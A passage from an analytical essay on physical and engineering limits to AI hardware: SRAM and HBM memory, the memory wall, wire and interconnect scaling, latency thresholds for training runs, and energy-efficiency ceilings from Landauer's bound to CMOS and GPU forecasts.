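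New kinds of memory have a worse record than new structures for old kinds. Kryder and Kim reviewed 13 of them and picked two as potential rivals to disks and flash by 2020, but neither displaced them. One of the two was phase-change memory, which stores a bit by melting and cooling a special glass. *The pace of progress* reports that many alternatives were under discussion in 2021, but that little has been heard of most of them since the failure of 3D XPoint, a memory developed by Intel and Micron.

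### SRAM stopped between two nodes

An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, four of which form a loop that holds its state as long as the power is on. The cell is fast and needs no capacitor, but it takes up far more area than a DRAM cell. The two halves of the loop have to be well matched, so random variation between small transistors is especially harmful. Designers made logic denser by using fewer fins and wires per cell, but they can't do the same with SRAM because its cells already had about as few as they could work with.

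TSMC's N5 process entered volume production in 2020. N3E, an improved version of the "3 nm" node that followed, has the same SRAM cell size. TSMC and Intel say their newest processes, N2 and 18A, reach 38 megabits per square millimeter, a gain of just under 20% after five years.

This reduces the benefit of denser logic. If a chip is half logic and half SRAM, and only the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, the same design needs 81% of its former area, so the chip as a whole is only 1.23 times as dense. On Google's second-generation AI chip, memory took up 44% of the silicon.

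Designers can still add SRAM by using more silicon. Since 2022 AMD has sold processors with an extra SRAM chip stacked on top, which adds cache without making any cell smaller. But a large language model needs hundreds of gigabytes, and the largest chip a lithography machine can print, 858 square millimeters, would hold about 4 gigabytes even if it contained nothing but SRAM at the new density.

### The memory wall of 1995

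Density is only one way memory can fall behind. In 1989 the computer scientist John Ousterhout warned that future machines were likely to be limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, as McKee (2003) recalled in a talk. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, turned the concern into a forecast about delay. Their average time to get a piece of data was

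average time = p × t_cache + (1 − p) × t_DRAM

where *p* is the share of requests that the cache can answer. They measured time in processor cycles and assumed that the cache always took one.

They deliberately chose favorable conditions. The cache was perfect, so it failed only the first time a program touched a piece of data, which they took to be 1% of requests. DRAM started out four times slower than the cache. Processors improved 80% a year and DRAM 7%, so the gap widened by a factor of 1.8 / 1.07, or 1.68, every year. After *n* years the average is

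0.99 + 0.01 × 4 × 1.68ⁿ

Counting from 1995, this gives an average access time of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. About one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passes five cycles, the processor spends its time waiting for memory and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee called that point the wall. In this example it arrives in about 2003. A miss rate of 0.2% delays it by only three years because the gap between processor and memory speeds grows exponentially.

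In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl, a computer scientist in Vienna, disputed the assumption that the miss rate is fixed. He pointed out that the number of first-time requests depends on how much memory a program uses and hardly at all on how many instructions it runs, so a program that works on the same data for longer has a lower miss rate. Caches also started fetching more data at a time, from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4, so one miss brought in data for several later requests. Programmers also reduced misses by reorganizing calculations to finish with each block of data before moving on to the next.

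The other failed assumption was that processors would keep getting faster as forecast. At the forecast rates, a DRAM access would have taken nearly 10,000 cycles by 2010. But power limits had stalled clock speeds six years earlier, which postponed the memory limit. With a delay of about 70 nanoseconds and a 3 GHz clock, an access in 2010 took around 200 cycles. At a 1% miss rate, the formula then gives an average of 3 cycles, safely below the wall.

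Wulf and McKee wrote that every prediction in the previous thirty years that computer performance would soon stop improving had been wrong because of unstated assumptions, and that theirs was "probably wrong too". Their date was wrong for most programs. But they were right that DRAM would get faster very slowly, and programs that access a large memory unpredictably do spend much of their time waiting for data.

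### The wall in AI chips

AI chips brought the problem back because their arithmetic speed grew much faster than clock speeds had. Their designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several DRAM chips next to the processor. Vertical connections run through the stack, and data wires link it to the processor. A stack with 1,024 of these wires, each carrying 7.2 billion bits per second, delivers 0.92 terabytes per second, and eight such stacks deliver 7.4.

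*Missing the Memory Wall* had proposed going further by combining simpler processors and memory on one chip. HBM is a compromise that keeps them on separate chips and moves them closer together. It greatly increases bandwidth but does not shorten the delay before the first data arrive.

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show how the two sides have grown. The last column divides arithmetic by bandwidth, which gives the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte it reads to stay busy:

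| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | HBM capacity (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 16 | 0.60 | 77 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 32 | 0.90 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 32 | 1.23 | 224 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 96 | 2.77 | 166 |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 192 | 7.37 | 312 |

Between TPU v2 in 2017 and v7 in 2025, arithmetic speed grew 50-fold and memory bandwidth 12-fold, about 63% and 37% a year. The growth was uneven, and v5p had more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than v4.

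How much the memory wall matters depends on the task. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about 2*n*³ operations. Reading both and writing the result moves 3*n*² numbers, or 6*n*² bytes at 16 bits each, so the chip performs *n*/3 operations per byte. When *n* is 10,000, that is more than 3,000 operations per byte, ten times what TPU v7 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Most of the arithmetic in training a large model has this form, so the memory wall has not stopped training compute from growing.

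Generating text, by contrast, requires a chip to read every weight the model uses to produce one token for one user. Each weight takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs one operation per byte. A TPU v7 would have to serve about 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the model has 100 gigabytes of weights, a single chip can't give any one user more than 74 tokens per second, even with faster arithmetic. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. Reinforcement learning faces the same constraint during training because the model has to generate many answers to learn from.

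### Paying for HBM

The HBM on a TPU grew 12-fold in eight years, from 16 to 192 gigabytes. At one doubling a decade, denser DRAM would account for a factor of about 1.7. Most of the remaining factor of seven has to come from more silicon, through taller stacks and more of them. Unlike a layer of flash, each layer of an HBM stack is a complete DRAM chip with its own manufacturing and testing costs.

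HBM made up 52% of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 and 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Manufacturers got past flash's limit with a structure that also made each bit cheaper. They don't have one for DRAM yet, so AI developers have gotten past DRAM's limit mainly by spending more. 3D DRAM could do for DRAM what that structure did for flash if it reaches factories, but until then the supply of HBM depends heavily on how many DRAM chips manufacturers can produce and stack.

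In October 2026, Epoch AI used that supply to estimate how much AI the world could run. It calculated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model running at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The estimates differ because a smaller model, or one that stores less for each conversation, needs less memory to serve the same number of users.

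## Interconnect limits on the chip and between chips

Data also has to travel across chips and between them. Unlike transistors, wires don't get faster as they shrink, so engineers have predicted since the mid-1990s that wiring would limit computer performance.

### Why wires don't speed up

A signal arrives when enough charge has flowed through a wire to change the voltage at its far end. Resistance slows the flow, and capacitance determines how much charge has to flow. Both are proportional to the wire's length, so

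delay ∝ R × C × length²

where *R* and *C* are the resistance and capacitance per unit of length.

Suppose engineers shrink a wire's width, thickness and spacing by a factor of 1.4, a typical step between nodes. The cross-section halves, so *R* doubles. *C* barely changes, because neighboring wires have smaller sides but sit closer together. A wire between adjacent circuits also gets 1.4 times shorter, and its delay changes by

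2 × 1 × (1/1.4)² ≈ 1

so it stays the same while the transistors get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip doesn't get shorter, so its delay doubles.

The 1994 US industry roadmap projected how much wires would slow down between 1995 and 2007, in a table reproduced in slides by Ho (2002) of the University of Texas at Austin. Resistance per unit of length in the lowest wiring layer would rise ninefold and capacitance 1.6-fold, so a wire of fixed length would become 14 times slower. Clock speeds would rise fivefold, so the delay in that wire would take up about 70 times as large a share of each clock cycle.

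### Bohr's forecast and the repeaters

In *Interconnect scaling*, Intel engineer Mark Bohr (1995) called wiring "the real limiter" of high-performance chips and judged that two familiar remedies would soon stop helping. Taller wires have less resistance, but the benefit peaks when they are about twice as tall as wide. Adding more wiring layers also helps, but he expected this to reach "practical limits" in a few generations. After that, chips would need new metals, new insulators and better circuit design.

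Later plans fit this forecast well. ITRS's *Interconnect* (2001) planned for wires 1.6 to 2.5 times as tall as they were wide through 2016. It planned eight wiring layers for 2001, up from four or five in 1995, but only three more over the next fifteen years. Some projections had been far higher. Design & Reuse's *SoC interconnect crisis* reports James Meindl's prediction that better circuit design could reduce the number of layers needed from 80 to about 10.

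A widely copied graph from the 1997 roadmap made the gap in speed between wires and transistors look worse than it was. In *The Future of Wires*, Ho, Mai and Horowitz (2001) pointed out that the graph showed the delay of a single transistor with nothing attached, about 5 picoseconds. A simple logic circuit driving four others took about 90 picoseconds in worst-case conditions. The graph also kept every wire at a fixed length, although most wires get shorter along with the circuits they connect. They concluded that only the wires crossing the chip were a serious problem, and that designers could contain it with repeaters.

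A repeater is a small amplifier partway along a wire. Cutting a wire into *n* segments with a repeater for each gives

delay = (delay of the uncut wire) / n + n × (delay of one repeater)

If an uncut wire takes 1,000 picoseconds to carry a signal and each repeater adds 40, dividing the wire into five segments reduces the total to 400 picoseconds, 200 for the wire and 200 for the repeaters. A wire twice as long would take 4,000 picoseconds uncut but only 800 in ten segments. With repeaters, delay grows in proportion to length instead of its square, but the repeaters use power and space on the chip. Horowitz (2000), in *VLSI Scaling*, wrote that wires "are not getting worse, they just are not getting better."

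Others expected wires to hold back the whole processor. *Will Physical Scalability Sabotage Performance Gains?* (1997) forecast that with features below 0.25 microns, a signal might reach only an unacceptably small part of the chip in one clock tick. That part shrinks as clock speed rises. At the 28.8 GHz that the ITRS forecast for 2016, even light in a vacuum travels about 10 mm per tick, less than half the width of the largest chip. Because clock speeds stalled, the wire problem never became that severe.

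Designers also divided processors into cores that work mostly on nearby data, much as Ho and colleagues had expected. ITRS's *Interconnect* (2015) credits this change with relieving some of the delay in long wires. Bohr was right about the wires and about what chips would need. His title suggests that wiring would limit performance most, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising before wiring did.

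### Copper helped once

Copper was the first new material. Its resistivity in thin films is 2.2 microohm-centimeters, a third less than aluminum's 3.3. Manufacturers couldn't etch copper with reactive gases as they did aluminum, so they cut trenches in the insulator, filled them with copper and polished away the excess. IBM made the first working copper microprocessor in 1997 and began volume production in 1998, according to *Advanced Interconnects* (Baklanov, Adelmann and colleagues, 2014).

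Narrower wires have since lost part of this gain. Copper drifts into the insulator unless a barrier lines the trench, and the barrier conducts poorly. In a trench 12 nm wide, about the size of the finest wires on today's chips, a 2 nm barrier on each side leaves two-thirds of the width for copper. Electrons in such a thin wire also collide often with its surfaces and the boundaries between its crystals, so copper's resistivity rises steeply below a width of about 20 nm.

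The 2001 ITRS warned about these collisions, but its table still required resistivity to stay at 2.2 through 2016. In 2015 the ITRS reported that researchers had found no solution. It listed tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium as possible replacements because their resistivity rises less as wires get thinner.

### The insulator targets slipped by a decade

Transistor designers wanted a gate insulator with a high *k*, but insulators between wires should have a low one, because capacitance is proportional to *k*. A vacuum has a *k* of 1, against about 4 for silicon dioxide, so a better insulator can cut wire delay at most fourfold. The roadmaps planned to get most of the way there:

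| Year | Target *k*, 1994 roadmap | Target *k*, 2001 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2.9 | – |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.6 |
| 2004 | below 2 | 2.6–3.1 |
| 2007 | 1–2 | 2.3–2.7 |
| 2010 | – | 2.1 |
| 2013 | – | 1.9 |
| 2016 | – | 1.8 |

The 2001 figures are effective values, which include the thin protective layers around the main insulator. In 2015 the ITRS gave an effective value of 2.55 to 3.00, about what the 2001 edition had expected for 2004. The planners had relaxed their targets gradually. According to the Japanese industry association JEITA, the 2003 revision alone moved them back about three years. ITRS's *Interconnect Summary* (2013) attributes another change to "little progress in materials."

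Chemists can lower *k* by adding tiny pores to the insulator, but porous materials are soft, crack easily and don't stick well to metal. Baklanov and colleagues add that the plasma used to cut trenches damages the material to a depth of 5 to 10 nm. If two wires are 20 nm apart, the plasma damages at least half of the insulator between them, because it cuts in from both sides.

One forecast from 2004 was much more accurate than the roadmaps. *Alternative Strategies May Supplant Low-k Materials Development for Future ICs* (2004) reported that speakers at a Sematech symposium supported Sematech's view that effective dielectric constants below 2.5 might cost too much to be practical for every design. Eleven years later, the industry still hadn't gone below 2.5. At the time of the forecast, Sematech's members could already see how much trouble the less porous materials were causing in their factories.

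By 2015 the ITRS had declared "the end of materials solutions" for insulators and was relying on air gaps (empty spaces between the wires). Manufacturers had already introduced them in flash memory and then in processors, earlier than previous editions had projected.

In 2001 the ITRS stated that chip-wide wiring would require optical or radio links on the chip, and it expected production to begin around 2010. Neither arrived, and chips worked without them, yet the 2015 edition made nearly the same claim about the long term.

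### Power from the back

Wires also have to deliver power. A 1,000-watt AI chip running at 1 volt draws 1,000 amperes. If the wires that supply it have a combined resistance of only 0.1 milliohm, they lose

1,000 A × 0.0001 ohm = 0.1 V

which is a tenth of the supply voltage, and turn 100 watts into heat. Chips have traditionally received power through the same stack of layers that carries signals, where space is scarce. With backside power delivery, which puts the power wires behind the silicon, they can be thicker.

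Intel uses this method in its 18A process, now in high-volume production. In May 2026, TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* described it in a laptop processor already on sale. Intel says the method reduces the worst voltage drops by up to a factor of ten and shrinks blocks of circuits by up to 11%. Speed improves by only up to 4% at the same power, according to Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*.

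TSMC and Samsung are also investing heavily in backside power delivery (Fan, 2026, *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm*). In November 2026, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described TSMC's version, A16, as a target that had yet to bring in revenue. Like the switch to copper, backside power delivery is a one-time gain, but it shrinks circuits without requiring finer printing.

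### Copper or light between chips

Engineers sometimes say that copper links will fail at a particular data rate, but the rate alone doesn't determine the limit. In 1997 Miller and Ozaktas, in *Limit to the Bit-Rate Capacity of Electrical Interconnects from the Aspect Ratio*, derived an approximate bound for a bundle of wires:

capacity ≈ B₀ × (cross-section / length²)

For good cables with simple on-off signals, *B₀* is about 10^15 bits per second. A bundle with a cross-section of 1 square centimeter can carry about 100 gigabits per second over one meter and about 1 gigabit per second over ten meters. Shrinking all of the bundle's dimensions, including its length, by the same factor doesn't change its capacity.

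The bound applies to one way of sending signals. Equalization, which corrects for the distortion a wire adds, raises *B₀* to between 10^17 and 10^18. Designers can also raise the maximum data rate by using thicker cables or putting the chips closer together. A forecast that copper will fail at 100 gigabits per second therefore can't be scored unless it specifies the wire's length and thickness and the signaling method.

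Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized AI system introduced in 2024, connects 72 processors through copper cables with a combined bandwidth of about 130 terabytes per second, or about 10^15 bits per second. For one-meter cables carrying simple signals, the formula would require a total cable cross-section of one square meter. Equalization reduces this to 10 to 100 square centimeters, which fits in a rack. Ten-meter cables would need a hundred times the cross-section, which makes optical fiber much more attractive at that distance.

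By 2026, optics had replaced copper for most links between racks of AI chips, but copper still connected the chips within a rack. Google's TPU v7, for example, uses copper within each 64-chip rack and optical links between racks to join up to 9,216 chips. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* finds that bandwidth met or exceeded the ambitious targets in its author's 2021 forecast, while optical technology was "taking its time." A forecast that bandwidth would stall without a rapid switch to optics would therefore have been wrong.

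### Why twice the chips may not halve training time

Doubling the chips in a training cluster halves the training time only if each chip stays as busy as before. Suppose each chip handles a *d* × *d* × *d* block of a matrix multiplication. It performs *d*³ multiplications but exchanges only about *d*² numbers with other chips, so the ratio of arithmetic to communication is proportional to *d*. Dividing the same job among eight times as many chips halves *d*, so each chip must exchange twice as much data per multiplication.

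Once the network can't keep up, each added chip helps less. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate that the share of time each chip spends on useful arithmetic then falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the number of chips would therefore cut training time by about 40% instead of 50%.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives or a calculation finishes, sets a harder limit. A model's layers have to run in order, and so do the updates to its weights. When these delays take up all the available time, adding chips doesn't speed up training.

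### The thresholds at 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Testing these limits directly would take millions of GPUs, the graphics processors used for AI, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator. For a training run of a given size, it infers the model's shape and the batch size (the amount of text processed per update). It then tries different ways to divide the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

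Their baseline cluster uses Nvidia's H100, in groups of eight joined by a fast connection called NVLink, with a slower network between groups. They call a run efficient if the chips achieve at least 80% of the utilization that a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the largest efficient runs are:

| Assumed system | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
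| H100 baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Baseline, with batch size growing much faster | 3 × 10^33 |

The abstract rounds the first threshold to 10^28. The older A100's threshold is slightly higher than the H100's, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than network speed between the two chips. A faster chip can therefore make clusters inefficient at a smaller size, although each run still finishes sooner or needs fewer chips.

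The second threshold, 2 × 10^31 FLOP, is a "latency wall" that no number of chips can overcome under the same assumptions. Readers can check it in a few steps:

- A model with 100 layers needs 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for each update. At 9 microseconds each, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months allow about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per update, the model trains on about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
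- At the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, the model has about 4.4 × 10^14 weights.
- Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The result depends on the square of several of these assumptions, so doubling the batch size, halving the latency or training for six months instead of three would each raise the wall fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate reliable only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They doubt that anything like current technology could cut latency more than tenfold, which would limit the gain from better networks to a hundredfold.

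Better training methods could do more to raise the wall. In the paper's most optimistic case for batch size, it rises to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and a training run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. The paper describes such rapid growth in batch size as speculative. The simulator also ignores broken chips, which makes its results too favorable.

Cost may limit training runs before latency does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars. A run at the first threshold would have cost more than $20 billion, which the largest companies could pay.

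### The first threshold is still untested

The paper projected that if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, runs would reach the first threshold in about three years, in late 2027, and the wall about four years after that. The summary of Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* mentions both limits and says "we may hit these in ~3 years", which makes the wall look much closer than the paper does.

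The largest systems of 2026 are probably still too small for a test. Suppose a developer trains for three months on 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of the peak:

400,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the first threshold. Leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders can't rule out a larger run. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated in 2024 that data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, already under discussion for 2030, would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If developers build these campuses and use them for runs of that size, the test should come by the end of the decade.

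By then the baseline will be out of date. An NVL72 rack already connects 72 GPUs at full NVLink speed, compared with eight in the simulation, so its threshold may be closer to the one for a cluster with NVLink throughout. A successful run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on such racks wouldn't show that the calculation for H100s was wrong. A fair test would also require developers to disclose what share of peak speed their chips achieved.

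## Ceilings calculated from physics for AI chips

A forecaster can calculate how good a chip could ever become instead of guessing when progress will stop. Most such calculations concern energy, because a data center with a fixed power supply can do more arithmetic only if each operation uses less energy. The usual measure is operations per joule, where a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Recent estimates of the remaining room for improvement range from a factor of about three to a factor of three million, depending largely on what each forecaster assumed would stay the same.

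### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow that loss of disorder unless the surroundings gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum per bit is

k_B × T × ln 2

where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this comes to

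1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

so a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Working chips are nowhere near this. The next table uses attojoules (10^-18 joules). Its two middle rows come from Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, and the last follows from the H100's rated speed and power.

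| Event | Energy (attojoules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the bound | 0.0029 | 1 |
| Switching a transistor reliably | 0.4 | 140 |
| Switching one of today's best transistors | 30–50 | 10,000–17,000 |
| One 16-bit operation on Nvidia's H100 | 700,000 | 250 million |

The gap between the first two rows is the extra energy needed for reliability. Heat jostles electrons at random, and the chance that it pushes a bit over an energy barrier *E* is roughly e^(−E / k_B T). With a barrier of k_B × T × ln 2, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second has about 3 × 10^27 chances for an error in a year. To expect fewer than one error, *E* has to exceed 63 k_B T. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum at about 100 k_B T.

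Today's transistors use about a hundred times more than that because of their voltage. The gate they simulated has a capacitance of 64 attofarads, and at 0.7 volts

C × V² = 64 × 0.7² ≈ 31 attojoules.

Designers can't lower the voltage much, for the same reason that clock speeds stalled. The figure in the last row is much higher still because a single multiplication involves thousands of switching events, and the chip also has to charge wires and fetch data.

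Erasing bits faster also takes more energy. Erasure can reach Landauer's bound only if it takes infinitely long, and the extra heat falls only in inverse proportion to the time allowed, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025). Experiments with microscopic beads, trapped ions and tiny magnets have confirmed the bound, but *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) notes that practical erasure gives off much more heat.

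DRAM, a common kind of memory, can't reach Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, even with unlimited time. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) erased a silicon DRAM cell about 2,000 times at room temperature while counting the individual electrons on its capacitor. The cell never reached the minimum, however slowly they erased it. Reaching it requires a memory with two stable states that can be merged gradually. A DRAM capacitor has only one, so a stored bit is always out of equilibrium, and its energy turns into heat as soon as the transistor turns on. Their formulas imply that erasure uses about six times Landauer's minimum at an error rate of 0.2%, and more at lower error rates. They expect the same constraint in most circuits built from transistors and capacitors.

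### How far digital CMOS can go

A useful ceiling for chips like today's therefore has to start well above Landauer's bound. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated one for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors. They split the energy of one operation into a part for transistors and a part for wires:

energy = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

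They left out leakage because they found it negligible in comparison. Each input has a range, meant to describe the best chip anyone could build:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| *N*, switches per 4-bit operation, each charging one wire | 30–3,000 |
| *C*, wire capacitance per meter | 20–200 picofarads |
| *L*, length of each wire | 12.5–190 nm |
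| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts |

With every input at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and the wires use 55, which gives 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15. Their estimate is about half as high because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in each draw.

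To compare their estimated limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to 16-bit numbers. The circuitry for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10^14. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12, about 207 times lower. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, and they summarize the result as room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. GPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the central estimate around 2044.

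Much of the uncertainty comes from *N*. The low figure of 30 assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any moment. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock tick, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, it uses about ten times as many transistors as the bare multiplier, and nobody knows how much of that overhead designers could remove.

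The estimate is also optimistic because its wire lengths cover the arithmetic units but not the path to DRAM. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from DRAM, or 40 per byte. Even in a large matrix multiplication, with about 3,300 operations per byte, memory alone would use 12 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation, while the 16-bit ceiling allows only 3.4 in total. Unless memory access takes less energy or chips reuse data even more, the remaining possible improvement shrinks from a factor of 207 to about 46.

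New manufacturing nodes won't deliver the improvement quickly either. If each node came three years after the last and cut power use by 30%, the most TSMC expects from A14, a 207-fold gain would take 15 nodes, or 45 years. To reach it in 20 years, most of the progress would have to come from chip design.

A limit on chips' energy efficiency eventually limits how much computing a dollar can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so cheaper chips would lower the cost of computing a great deal before the price of electricity mattered. But at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, the same electricity price allows at most 10^22 operations per dollar even if the chips are free, about 2,000 times what an H100 offers at full speed. The efficiency ceiling is remote for a single training run. Ho and colleagues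 calculate that a year of the world's energy supply would allow about 10^35 FLOP, far above the latency wall of 2 × 10^31 FLOP that Erdil helped to calculate a year later.

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, cite Ho and colleagues for a much lower ceiling on efficiency. They put the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation, while Ho and colleagues' own figure is 3.4 at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, already uses less than 100 at 4 bits. Nvidia rates it at 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, and Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives its power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which works out to 51 to 66 femtojoules per operation, counting multiplications and additions separately. However, Katti and colleagues don't say which number format they mean, and Rubin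 still needs about 500 femtojoules per operation at 16 bits.

### Epoch's plateau for GPUs

A year before the CMOS paper, Epoch AI had calculated a ceiling on the speed of a single GPU. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explained 95% of the variation in their speed:

speed ≈ 10^10.07 × cores^0.92 × size^−0.40

Here speed is in 32-bit operations per second, a core is one of the GPU's many small processing units, and size is the node's length in nanometers. With these exponents, shrinking from 3 nm to 0.7 nm would directly raise speed only 1.8-fold. Smaller transistors help more by making room for more cores.

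The model extends the trends in transistor size and core count until each reaches a limit. Epoch AI took 0.7 nm as the smallest possible transistor size because researchers had built an experimental transistor with a fin about that wide in 2020, but it considered limits up to about 3 nm likely. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each one, and no GPU in the data had used fewer than 600,000 per core. The median date is 2030 for the size limit and 2033 for the core limit. In the model, speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second.

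Epoch AI had no transistor dimensions for most GPUs, so it based its dates on node labels and argued that labels and dimensions had moved together. But the labels are marketing names and can fall below 0.7 nm even if transistors don't. imec's roadmap reaches the 0.7 nm label in 2033 with neighboring gates still 42 nm apart. The model therefore can't be used to predict when transistors will reach the atomic limit.

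The predicted speed doesn't depend on the date in the same way, and the newest chips allow a partial check. The ratings below, in trillions of operations per second, come from the manufacturers and from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*:

| Chip | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 16-bit, matrix units | 4-bit, matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 157 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
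| AMD MI455X | 315 | 5,000 | 40,300 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 130 | 4,000 | 35,000 |
| Epoch AI's ceiling | 100–1,000 | not modeled | not modeled |

All three chips are inside the predicted band, but that is weak evidence for a plateau because the plateau wasn't predicted to start before 2027 and AMD doubled its 32-bit rating from one chip to the next. The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, has 320 billion transistors, four times as many as the H100, whereas Epoch AI assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size. If a GPU of ordinary size passes 10^15, the predicted value will have been too low. A flat 32-bit rating would be harder to interpret, because Nvidia now devotes much of its silicon to matrix units and may not want faster 32-bit cores.

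The model excludes matrix units (Nvidia calls them tensor cores), which do most of the arithmetic in AI. It also excludes 3D stacking. Epoch AI stated both exclusions, but as a limit for AI work, 10^15 is already too low by a factor of 4 or 5 at 16 bits and 35 to 40 at 4 bits.

The forecast also depends on which GPUs the model is fitted to. When fitted to typical GPUs instead of the fastest, the model predicts a plateau between 2032 and 2044, at up to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Both versions should approach the same physical limit, but Epoch AI has more confidence in the one fitted to the fastest GPUs.

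The forecast's estimate of price-performance, 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, is too high to use for AI timelines. It is the total number of operations one GPU at the ceiling would perform in three years, not divided by the GPU's price. Dividing by a price of $10,000 gives 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar.

### Cannell's prediction for 2028

In late 2021 Jacob Cannell, who writes about the energy limits of brains and computers, gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times. He was commenting on an essay about the future of AI hardware by Veedrac, who was more pessimistic about efficiency. Veedrac's follow-up, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, reports an interim estimate by the AI model Claude that efficiency grew 2.9-fold in four years for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Continued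 for seven years, that trend would give 6.4-fold growth by 2028, not the roughly 8-fold stated in the follow-up.

Since then the 16-bit trend has stalled. The leading AI chip of late 2021, Nvidia's A100, was rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per joule. Rubin reaches 1.7 to 2.2 trillion per joule, a gain of 2.2 to 2.8 times, and Sharma notes that it is not clearly more efficient than the previous generation. Nvidia advertises that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as that generation, but that figure is for complete systems running a particular model, and operations per joule don't measure it.

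If lower-precision arithmetic counts, the tenfold efficiency gain Cannell predicted arrived two years early. Rubin can train models with 4-bit arithmetic at 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule, about 20 to 25 times what the A100 achieved with 16-bit arithmetic, which was normal for training in 2021. Counting lower precision fits Cannell's reasoning, because he attributed about a factor of five to low-precision matrix units and only about a factor of two to better manufacturing. At 16-bit precision, progress is behind his prediction. A hundredfold gain still looks unlikely even with lower precision.

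### What each ceiling holds fixed

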